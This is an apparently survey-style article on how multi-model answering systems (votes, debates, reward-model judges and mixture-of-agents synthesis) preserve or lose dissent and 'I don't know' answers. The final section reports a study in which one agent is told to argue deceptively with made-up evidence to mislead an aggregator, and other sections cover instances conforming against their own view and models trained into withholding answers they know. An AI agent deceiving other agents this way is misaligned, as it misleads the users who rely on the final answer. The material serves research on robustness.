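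Ma and Zhang compared three sources of fresh evidence. After a 16-response vote, they collected eight more answers and overruled the vote only if at least a set number of the eight agreed on a different answer.

- More reasoning from the same model changed almost nothing. When the vote was wrong, the new responses mostly failed to agree on any answer.
- Programs that the model wrote and a computer ran were more useful. When six of the eight had to agree, they corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.
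- Responses from a stronger model corrected up to 9.04 errors per 100. But the combination never clearly beat the stronger model on its own. When the weakest model supplied the original vote, simply voting on the stronger model's eight responses was more accurate at every threshold.

An operator with access to a better model should therefore probably use it directly. The result for running code is more interesting because code adds a check that doesn't depend on another opinion, though it only works for questions a program can answer.

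### Instances that read each other's answers before voting

So far, dissent has at least reached the combining rule. In many systems the instances first read one another's answers and may revise their own. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of such discussions from four behaviours that earlier studies had reported:

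1. *Withholding.* An instance that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway, with probability *c*.
2. *Internalising.* An instance that has done so adopts that answer as its own, with probability *a*.
3. *Reconsidering.* An instance that states its own answer may think again, and the more dissent it sees, the more likely this is. The number *ρ* sets how strongly it reacts.
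4. *Correcting.* An instance that thinks again ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

The last two combine into a net correction rate, γ = ρ(2r − 1), which is positive only if reconsidering leads to the right answer more than half the time. Suppose nearly all the instances start out wrong. In each round, the small correct minority is multiplied by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The term *ca* is the loss from instances that withhold the right answer and then abandon it. The term (1 − c)γ is the gain from dissent that instances state openly. The minority grows if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when *c* is below the critical value

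c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, with *a* = 0.5, *ρ* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, γ is 0.6 and the critical value is about 0.55. The correct minority grows by 16% per round if instances withhold 40% of their dissent, and shrinks by 17% if they withhold 70%.

Mansuri and colleagues then estimated these rates for nine language models. In their main task, each instance held different clues, and only the pooled clues revealed the answer. After each round, they also asked every instance for a private answer. Asking for honesty reduced withholding, and asking for cohesion increased it. As predicted, the further a team's withholding rate was above its critical value, the less discussion improved accuracy. This relationship also held on two other tests, but not clearly on a third, where reconsidering did more harm than good.

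Reasoning models withheld less information, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared clues that supported their own choice. Discussion helped more when their reasoning was switched off.

"Withholding" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. An instance counts as withholding if its last private answer differed from the majority's and it now states the majority's answer, so an instance that the others had persuaded would count too. In a follow-up, Mansuri and colleagues made four models state their private answers, which helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three already gave the same answers in public and in private, so this requirement could not bring back their dissent.

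Either way, the dissent disappears before the vote. A system that would have abstained on a six-to-four split instead gets ten matching answers and returns that answer, because it meets the vote threshold.

### What remains inside an instance that gives in

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for abandoned views in the models' internal activations. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located requires identifying Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. An instance first answered alone. Three scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the instance answered again.

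Four open models gave in at very different rates: 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou examined each instance as it began its second answer, using a tool that translates activations into the words a model is ready to produce. They measured how often the middle step from the first answer ranked among the top 100 tokens, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated name. Among instances that had given in, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma, so these instances still represented the premise of their first answer while giving a different answer. For Llama the difference was only 0.03, but it rose to 0.25 when the instance could not see its own earlier answer.

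Hiding that earlier answer made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of the questions instead of 8%, although Llama gave in less often. A designer who removes earlier answers from the prompt to save space could cause a lot of conformity without noticing.

Ni and Zou stress that a model can represent a premise without believing it. The model may just work out "Spain" whenever it reads the question. The best evidence that the premise still matters is that artificially strengthening it brought back the original answer in up to 41% of cases with the small Qwen model and 19% with the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated name. Strengthening the premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

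Voting on the hidden views did not improve accuracy, either. When copies of each model debated freely, a vote based on their activations after the first round of discussion was right 69–79% of the time, compared with 71–81% for a vote on their stated answers.

### Whether discussion corrects more errors than it spreads

The case for discussion is strongest when instances know different things. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, discussion produced large gains on HiddenBench, a test in which each private clue rules out one option. Teams with a wrong initial majority recovered more often than the mathematical model predicted. They recovered when instances shared their private clues, which a vote on the first answers could not have used.

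When all the instances have the same information, the results are much weaker. *Debate or Vote* (2025) tracked the average accuracy of small Qwen instances over five rounds. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA, but fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on school mathematics and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups that started with a wrong majority ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time, with both Qwen and Llama models. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama. Discussion therefore removed much of the dissent that could have been used to detect the error.

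*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two theoretical accounts of debate. In the first, instances treat each other's responses as evidence about the question, and debate can beat a vote. In the second, each instance only adds the answers it sees to a running count, so its chance of being right stays the same on average from round to round, because popular answers gain whether or not they are correct. The second account fits the flat results in *Debate or Vote*, but it does not predict the steady fall in accuracy on formal logic.

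A model instance may change its answer even without discussion. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared reading others' answers with reflecting again, using 1,040 questions on which five GPT-4o instances disagreed. Of the 5,200 individual answers, only 3,277 (63%) were stable under reflection alone. A study that counts every switch as conformity will therefore overestimate conformity.

Telling instances to care about being right doesn't seem to protect correct dissenters. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) changed the prompt to offer a payoff for correct answers and found that instances did not switch from right to wrong answers significantly less often. In many cases they switched more often.

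Newer models rarely change their answers when they debate questions of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 political and social questions. The models' final choice matched their initial one in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, but the agreement they expressed varied with their instructions. They reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies when told to be friendly and in 9.5–19.3% when told to be hostile. A system that judges consensus by the tone of a discussion would therefore mostly be measuring the tone it had told the models to take.

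Discussion seems worthwhile mainly when instances hold different evidence. Whether or not they do, the system can store each instance's first answer before the discussion starts, to keep a record of any dissent that later disappears.

### Don't-know answers in a discussion

All of these studies follow substantive answers. No published study appears to track whether an instance that starts with "I don't know" still says so after reading the other instances' answers. *EARS* (2026) is the nearest work. It uses a specialised model's abstention as a signal to the rest of a larger system, but does not follow abstentions through a debate. Some existing methods could not detect an instance abandoning its "I don't know". Mansuri and colleagues, for example, code every answer as correct or incorrect, so an instance that moved from "I don't know" to a wrong answer would show no change.

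Don't-know answers are probably more fragile than dissent, because an instance without an answer has no position to maintain. One version of Ni and Zou's experiment hints at this. The instance received the three wrong answers before it had given any answer in the conversation, and it followed them on 43–77% of the questions, depending on the model, although each model had answered all of those questions correctly alone.

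## When a judge picks one response

In a plurality vote, a lone abstention loses to any answer that two instances share. A judge can still pick the abstention, because it compares the responses themselves rather than counting how many instances gave each one. Whether it does depends on how it scores the abstention against an answer and on how many competing answers there are.

The standard method is *best-of-N selection*, which Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe as follows:

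1. The system draws *N* responses to the prompt independently.
2. A *reward model*, typically a language model adapted to output a number instead of text, gives each response one score.
3. The system returns the response with the highest score.

Other judges read two responses side by side and pick the better one. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests both kinds of judge. If a pairwise judge's choices fit a single ranking, a knockout tournament picks the same winner as best-of-N. Either way, the user receives one response unchanged, so if only one instance abstains, the user sees either just that abstention or no sign of it.

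Adding candidates can make the output worse. Yu and colleagues used a small Llama model and found that accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. More candidates make it more likely that one gets an undeservedly high score, and an "I don't know" response must then outscore it to be picked. Yu and colleagues' remedy lowers the scores of responses that look unlike the model's usual output, which kept accuracy at 81.1% on the mathematics problems. They did not test it on abstentions. "I don't know" is unusual output for a model that rarely abstains, so the remedy might lower its score further.

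### The odds for a lone abstention

Suppose one of *N* instances abstains and the others answer. Let *b* be the probability that the abstention outscores any one of the answers. The system returns the abstention only if it outscores all *N* − 1 of them, and if those comparisons are independent, the probability of that is

b^(N−1)

If a judge prefers the abstention to a typical answer 70% of the time (*b* = 0.7) and *N* = 8, this gives 0.7⁷, so the judge would return the abstention only about 8% of the time.

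| Chance of beating one answer | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 34% | 8% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 48% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% | 53% |

In practice the comparisons are not independent, because the abstention's single score enters all of them. If that score is high, the abstention tends to win every comparison. Let *u* be the share of possible answers that the abstention outscores, given its score. Its chance of survival is then the average of u^(N−1), while *b* is the average of *u*. The average of a power is never less than the power of the average, so the abstention's chance is at least b^(N−1), which is what it would be if the comparisons were independent. It can't exceed *b*, because the abstention has to beat at least one answer.

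With *b* = 0.7 and eight candidates, survival can therefore lie anywhere between 8% and 70%:

| How the comparisons are related | Chance that the abstention wins |
|---|---|
| Independent | 8% |
| Each response wins in proportion to a fixed strength | 25% |
| *b* is 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half | 35% |
| All seven answers have the same score | 70% |

In the second row, the abstention has a strength of 7/3 and each answer has a strength of 1. The abstention's chance of winning is 7/3 ÷ (7/3 + 1), or 70%, against one answer and 7/3 ÷ (7/3 + 7), or 25%, against seven. In the last row, seven copies of an answer count as a single competitor. A lone abstention therefore has its best chance with a judge when seven instances make the same mistake in the same words, although it would have no chance in a vote.

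Additional abstentions raise the chance that the system abstains by less than they would in a vote. If they all use the same stock phrase, they get about the same score, so each one helps only by replacing an answer. With independent comparisons and *b* = 0.7, an abstention wins 24% of the time when four of the eight instances abstain. When seven abstain, the system still returns the one answer 30% of the time.

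### How the scoring rule sets the odds

A judge's preference between an answer and an abstention depends largely on the grading it learned from. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. An answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p*, which is never less than the zero an abstention gets. This is why Kalai and colleagues argue that such tests reward guessing. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess on a test with four options is worth a quarter of a point on average. A reward model that had learned this grading perfectly would rank an abstention below any answer with some chance of being right, which makes *b* zero.

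Now let a correct answer earn R_c, a wrong one R_w and an abstention R_a. Answering has the higher expected score if

p · R_c + (1 − p) · R_w > R_a

and solving for *p* gives the confidence level below which abstaining is better:

p* = (R_a − R_w) / (R_c − R_w)

If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Scoring wrong answers 0 and abstentions 0.75 also gives 75%. *TIAR* (2026) notes that rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which developers also use in training, fix the threshold at 50% for every question. It proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with the question's difficulty.

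Ravikumar applied a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer to published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o dropped from second place to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only 5.1% of the questions correctly but declined three quarters of them. A system that always abstained would have beaten all eight, because none of them was right on half of the questions it attempted. Because a penalty can favour a useless system in this way, Ravikumar recommends publishing abstention rates and results for a range of penalties.

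In best-of-N selection, a judge that followed such a rule would return the abstention whenever every answer fell below p*. If the judge's probabilities were consistent, adding candidates would do little harm. When a question has one correct answer, the probabilities of competing answers can't add up to more than 100%, so if p* were 50% or higher, at most one answer could beat the abstention. But a reward model scores each response separately, so its scores may not respect this limit. If each of seven different wrong answers has an independent 10% chance of being overrated enough to beat the abstention, at least one will beat it 52% of the time.

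The same rule lets a system abstain even when none of its instances did. The system returns the best answer only if that answer's score exceeds p*, as if every set of candidates included an abstention with a score of p*. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a selector to decide which answers to show. On trivia questions, the selector raised coverage and the average score, and lowered the share of wrong answers among those shown. The experiments covered one family of models and short questions in English.

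Writing the scoring rule into a judge's prompt may not work, though it looks simpler. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gave each of 12 versions of small open models one of its own candidate answers, the probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule's threshold and 0 means ignoring it, they scored 0.037. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had more success with four frontier models, which abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a system that always abstains.

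### Hedged answers

An instance may also write "I'm not sure, but it was 2006". A vote would normally count only the date, but a judge also reads the hedge.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test that adds phrases of doubt or confidence to answers without changing whether they are correct. In one part of the test, the judge also saw a reference answer, so it could check correctness without relying on the hedge. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording, but only 47.8% of the same answers with a hedge and 90.1% with a phrase of confidence. For the larger Llama 3 70B, hedges reduced acceptance only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges went by correctness and showed no such bias.

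Adding hedges to a stronger model's responses also switched over 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model. In best-of-N selection, a judge with this bias would consistently pick the candidates that sound most certain.

These judges are two generations old, and judges have since improved in other respects. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same bias tests to judges from 2024 and 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Older judges are known to change their verdicts when the two responses swap places, but the newer ones hardly did. The tests did not cover hedging, so it is unclear whether current judges still mark it down.

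Cheaper judges give some reason for concern. Lukassen and colleagues also tested *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. When the better answer was written in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Good calibration did not prevent this. Hedges may cause a similar problem because they also change an answer's wording but not its content, though they change its tone much less.

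### Refusals and admissions of ignorance

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) is the most direct comparison of AI judges and people. It uses 49,938 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see replies from two models and choose the better one. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. He used a classifier with 88% accuracy to identify *ethical refusals*, made on grounds of harm or morality, and *technical refusals*, such as replies that the model can't access real-time data.

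| Type of response | Users: won / lost | GPT-4o: won / lost | Llama 3 70B: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% / 33% | 46% / 44% | 50% / 47% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% / 51% | 31% / 50% | 27% / 58% |
| Technical refusal | 16% / 46% | 27% / 59% | 24% / 66% |

The remaining cases were ties, which users declared far more often than the judges did. Having fewer ties would by itself raise the judges' win rates, so the ratio of wins to losses is a better measure. For ethical refusals, this ratio rises from 0.16 with users to 0.62 with GPT-4o and 0.46 with Llama. For technical refusals, it rises only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.45 and 0.37. After adjusting for length and the type of opposing response, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and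 GPT-4o.

Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that developers' safety training has taught the judges to value refusals. The data can't confirm that explanation, and the gap could also exist because the users wanted something from the prompts they had typed, while the judges had nothing at stake. Ethical refusals still lost more often than they won with both judges, so it would be too strong to say that the judges rewarded them.

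*PsychoSafe* (2026) provides similar evidence from a small sample of 50 responses. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model judge rated their psychological grounding 0.56 points higher than one human rater did and 0.94 points higher than another.

Technical refusals are the closest thing in Pasch's data to "I don't know" answers, but the category also covers tasks the model has no means of performing. Nobody seems to have directly compared how judges and people respond to a plain "I don't know the answer".

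Don't-know answers may also be harder for a judge to recognise than refusals. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on which responses were refusals, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. But when Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to detect abstentions, it missed a quarter of those that people had labelled.

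Other studies measure whether judges prefer an abstention when it is the right response. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,000 difficult pairs of responses to questions about supplied documents. Some pairs test whether the judge prefers a response that declines to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% consistent accuracy across all the pairs.

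In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) ran 14 open models as scorers on a test portion of those pairs. The models did only slightly better than chance, and most favoured the shorter response. Further training on such pairs improved the results, most of all on whether to abstain.

A common way to score a response is to add up the logarithms of its token probabilities. Each token makes the sum more negative, so short responses have an advantage. Suppose "I don't know" has five tokens with an average log probability of −1, and a full answer has 40 tokens with an average of −0.5. The sums are −5 and −20, so the abstention scores higher. If the score is the average per token instead, the answer scores higher. The sum can also favor answering, as when a one-word answer competes with an abstention that explains what is missing. Franzone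 and colleagues used the average for their own legal test because abstentions of varying length would otherwise have distorted the results.

A judge may also decline to judge. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. If the software treats a missing score as a formatting error and drops the candidate, a response can lose only because the judge declined to score it.

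### Missing evidence on more than two candidates

All of these preference studies compare two responses at a time. No published study appears to measure how often an abstention wins when a judge chooses among eight or more responses, and that rate can't be worked out from pairwise results alone. In Pasch's data, GPT-4o preferred an ethical refusal to its opponent 38% of the time, excluding ties. Against seven answers, the refusal would win 0.1% of the time if the comparisons were independent, 8% if each response had a fixed strength and won in proportion to it, and 38% if all seven answers had the same score. These figures also assume that every opponent resembles those on Chatbot Arena, some of which were refusals too.

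The closest evidence on larger choices comes from *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave models difficult selection problems with "none of the above" among the options. When no listed option was a solution, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. None of them chose it when a solution existed. If judges behave the same way, they will abstain too rarely, and almost never by mistake. But those models were solving problems themselves rather than judging responses that other instances wrote.

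Developers could fairly easily measure how often their system's judge picks an abstention when at least one candidate abstains. They would need questions with known answers, some unanswerable questions, and a log of the candidates' responses and the judge's choices.

### When a grader's doubt becomes a model's abstention

Developers also use judges as graders in training, where a verdict can affect many outputs. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) carried out 814 training runs that taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. By the formula above, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only if the grader is more likely than not to accept the answer.

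The models learned nothing about abstaining from a lenient judge. At its default setting, a judge based on Qwen accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers. A Llama model trained with it gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 for one trained with the answer key. Yue and Vance therefore made the judge stricter, until it accepted only 35% of answers. At that setting, it rejected any answer to which it gave less than a 98% probability of being correct. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%.

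Among the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about capitals of former states, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously known, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. It also still knew most of the former-state capitals, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases where it had abstained.

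To confirm the cause, they changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key does, the model withheld 5% of the former-state capitals when all twelve answers counted as right and 90% when all twelve counted as wrong. Only a breakdown by type of question exposed the missing category, because the overall figures were similar. Models trained with the strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and models trained with equally strict random rejections withheld 26.6.

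Using a majority vote of five judges did not help. Set to the same strictness, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models trained with it withheld 85% and 95% of the capitals they knew. Errors were again correlated, this time among the judges. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

No combining rule can undo this kind of abstention. If eight instances of the trained model all say "I don't know" about Rome, a judge has no answer to pick. But Yue and Vance tested only short factual questions. One attempt with refusals of harmful requests was inconclusive because the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories.

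A vote worked better than a judge as the source of the training signal. Yue and Vance drew 32 responses to each question from the untrained model. They rewarded the answer that at least 20 responses shared, or "I don't know" if there was no such answer. This method needed no judge or answer key, came within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key on average, and lost only about a tenth of the former-state capitals. It did worse with a Qwen model on trivia questions, where the model was so overconfident that even answers shared by 29 of 32 responses were right only half the time. Raising the threshold to 27 solved that, but finding the right threshold took a sample of questions with known answers.

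## When a model writes one answer from many

A model that synthesizes several responses writes a new text, whereas a judge returns one response unchanged. The synthesizing model can take a fact from one response and a caveat from another. If one instance answers "I don't know", the synthesis may include that as a sentence of doubt, give it as the whole reply or omit it. The model doesn't have to count the responses, so no number of matching responses guarantees any of these outcomes.

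### How a mixture of agents works

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, introduced the best-known method of this kind:

1. Several models, the *proposers*, answer the user's prompt separately.
2. A second layer of models receives the prompt and all of those answers, and each model writes an improved answer.
3. Any further layers do the same with the answers from the layer before.
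4. A single model, the *aggregator*, reads the last set of answers and writes the text that the user sees.

In symbols, the input to layer *i* + 1 is

x_{i+1} = ⊕[ A_{i,1}(x_i), …, A_{i,n}(x_i) ] + x_1

where *A_{i,j}* is the *j*-th model in layer *i* and *x_1* is the user's prompt. The sign ⊕ means placing the answers in a prompt that asks for a synthesis, and + joins two pieces of text.

Each layer sees only the output of the layer directly before it. With three layers, the final aggregator never sees the proposers' answers, so a proposer's doubt reaches it only if a second-layer model repeats that doubt. Suppose one of six proposers abstains and each of six second-layer models mentions that doubt with probability *q*. If *q* is above one in six, the doubt is on average more common in the second layer than in the first. If *q* is only 5% and the models act independently, there is a 74%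 chance that none of the six mentions it.

Wang and colleagues' standard system used six open models in three layers. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions for which a GPT-4 judge compares each response with one from an earlier GPT-4 model. The system's length-adjusted win rate was 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. Having the aggregator write a new answer also worked much better than having a model pick one of the six. But if the GPT-4 judge marks down hedges, as some older judges do, a synthesis that kept a proposer's hedges would score lower.

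In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". In the passages that Wang and colleagues reproduce, only one of the six proposers mentions that the song spent 12 weeks at the top of the US chart, but the aggregator included this in its reply. A false detail could get in the same way if no other response contradicted it and the aggregator didn't recognise the mistake.

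### What the aggregator's instructions leave out

In their prompt, Wang and colleagues warn the aggregator that some of the information "may be biased or incorrect", tell it to evaluate the responses critically, and ask for "a refined, accurate, and comprehensive reply". The prompt doesn't mention abstention or include instructions for handling responses that contradict each other. An aggregator may still abstain, but the request for a comprehensive reply probably makes that less likely.

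Later work has reused or adapted this prompt. In the *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) version, the aggregator can choose a single response or use the arguments in all of them to work out a better one. It must answer in the format that the original task requires, so it has explicit permission to abstain only if the task gives it. *ReM-MoA* (2026) trains a reviewer to score candidate reasoning from 1 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("correct and well-reasoned"). The scale has no level for a candidate that rightly declined to answer.

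*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a stricter procedure for disagreement that also ends in an answer. After a debate, one model checks whether all the agents' answers are equivalent. If they differ in any meaningful way, a moderator chooses the most likely answer and adds a confidence score from 0 to 100. The system has detected the disagreement but can express it only through the score. Adding "no agreed answer" to the moderator's options would be a small change to the prompt.

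### Synthesis from one model's own samples

The proposers can all be the same model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, kept the mixture-of-agents prompt but drew all six responses from the strongest proposer, WizardLM-2-8x22B. This system, Self-MoA, had a win rate of 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of six models and 53.1% for WizardLM alone.

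This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that six different proposers did better than six samples of one model, by 61.3% to 56.7%. The choice of model probably explains the difference. The 56.7% matches their result with Qwen1.5-110B as proposer, but with WizardLM as proposer they got 63.8%, which is better than the mixture. Li and colleagues ran more than 200 further experiments and found that the quality of the proposers mattered more than their diversity. But Chen found that a mixture does better than Self-MoA when the models are equally good.

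A long list of samples may not fit into the aggregator's context, the amount of text it can read at once, so Li and colleagues also built a sequential version. The aggregator synthesises the first few samples, then at each later step reads its latest synthesis together with the next few. The prompt repeats the current synthesis to bias the aggregator towards it. The order of the responses could therefore matter a lot, whereas it makes no difference in a vote. If the first synthesis leaves out an abstention from the first batch, that abstention does not appear in any later prompt. An abstention in a later batch appears alongside a repeated synthesis that already gives an answer, so the aggregator may give it less weight.

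Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses*, tested a simpler method, in which a model reads three of its own responses and writes a fourth. For school mathematics, they prompt the model to consider how consistent the responses are and to "provide a correct solution", but they don't tell it what to do if it can't find one.

The results for two small models on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA were as follows:

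| | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 32.1% | 41.1% |
| Plurality vote over four responses | 33.3% | 40.4% |
| Model picks one of three responses | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| Model writes a new answer from three responses | 35.0% | 42.2% |
| At least one sampled response is correct | 61.2% | 56.5% |

Writing a new answer beat picking one by the most when only one of three responses was correct. A vote would then either outvote the correct answer or have to break a three-way tie. But most correct minority responses still seem not to have made it into the final answer. With Llama, at least 26% of the questions had a correct response among the samples but a wrong final answer. Many of those correct responses must have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and no reader could have recognised them as right.

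More responses do not always improve this method's accuracy. On a set of competition problems, Llama's accuracy peaked at five responses and then fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble with the longer text. A single dissenting response could be especially easy to overlook in a long list.

### Answers that no instance gave

The same model sometimes wrote a correct answer when all three of its earlier responses were wrong. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives similar examples for longer tasks. Its aggregating agent inspects the records of several attempts. In one example, it assembles a correct solution from attempts that had all failed. In another, it picks a correct answer that only a minority of attempts had reached. The agent can use the majority's choice as a hint but doesn't have to follow it.

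This is how a synthesis can be correct even when every response is wrong, which votes and judges can't manage because they only choose among the responses. The gain could in principle be large, since none of the 16 responses had the correct answer in more than half of the wrong votes that Ma and Zhang examined.

The aggregator in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reads the instances' complete reasoning, even when all their final answers agree. Instances can reach the same wrong answer by different routes, and one instance's correct step may be enough to expose the mistake. To get more varied reasoning from a single model, the method rewords the question without changing its meaning. According to the paper, rewording doesn't help a majority vote because it leaves the correlation between the instances' errors unchanged. It helps the aggregator, which can use correct steps that a vote would discard.

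The paper reports that helpful corrections consistently outnumber harmful ones. That settles the direction of the change in accuracy, but operators may also care how many right answers the method spoils. Ma and Zhang express the change as

ΔA = (R − D) / N

where *R* is the number of wrong answers that became right, *D* is the number of right answers that became wrong, and *N* is the number of cases. Two methods with similar gains can differ in *D*. The programs in Ma and Zhang's tests introduced no errors when six out of eight had to agree. When only five had to agree, the net gain was similar, but the programs introduced 0.67 errors per 100 cases.

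An aggregator that can overturn a unanimous answer can presumably overturn a unanimous abstention too. Whether that would help depends on why the instances abstained. Some of the abstaining responses that Ling and colleagues studied had reached the correct conclusion in their reasoning, and an aggregator that read this reasoning might recover the answer. But if the question is unanswerable, overturning the abstention would replace several correct responses with a made-up answer.

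Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often leave doubts that appear in their reasoning out of their final answers. An aggregator that reads the full text could also restore those doubts, if its instructions allowed it.

### How much one response can sway the result

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured the influence of a single agent by making it deceptive. Their mixture, which had two layers of three agents and an aggregator based on Llama 3.1 70B, had a win rate of 49.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. They then told one second-layer agent, a much larger Llama model, to argue for the opposite of the other responses' conclusions, with false evidence if necessary. The win rate fell to 37.9%, about the same as the 38.1% that the aggregator's model scores alone.

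A second experiment shows that one agent can also have almost no effect. It used multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passages, so it had to rely on the other agents' arguments. Honest agents knew the correct answer and argued for it without stating it. There were two kinds of deceptive agent. A *promoter* was given a wrong answer and argued for it as if it were right. An *opposer* also attacked the right answer and could make up its arguments.

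| The one deceptive agent | Aggregator | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Opposer | Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Opposer | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Opposer, with the passage divided among the agents | Mixtral 8x22B | 92.8% | 44.3% |

In every row, the aggregator read three responses, one of them deceptive. A plurality vote would have treated all four cases alike. With synthesis, the loss ranged from 1 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the deceptive agent argued, which model wrote the answer and whether the other agents had enough information to contradict it. The promoter most resembles an ordinary dissenter who is wrong, and the aggregator rightly ignored it nearly every time. The aggregator might also ignore an instance that was right but merely stated its view.

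Early responses can have more influence than late ones. When three opposers made up the first layer, accuracy with the 70B aggregator fell to 23.2%, even though all three agents in the second layer had the passage and the correct answer. When the opposers were in the second layer instead, accuracy was 64.2%. Wolf and colleagues think this is because opposers in the second layer had read honest responses, which made their own arguments less deceptive.

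The most effective defences in the study work by removing minority responses. One of them, *Cluster & Filter*, converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, splits the responses into two groups by similarity and drops the smaller group. In the case where accuracy had fallen to 44%, dropping that group brought accuracy back to 82%. Keeping all the responses and telling the aggregator which group each belonged to raised it to only 55%.

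That is a conflict for a designer who wants to preserve honest doubt. Splitting three responses into two groups normally leaves one response alone, and the filter drops it even if no agent is being deceptive. A don't-know answer is worded so differently from a substantive answer that it would probably be the one dropped. Filtering makes sense if the operator has reason to expect sabotage, for example because outsiders supply some of the agents. With copies of one trusted model, filtering is more likely to discard abstentions than to stop sabotage.

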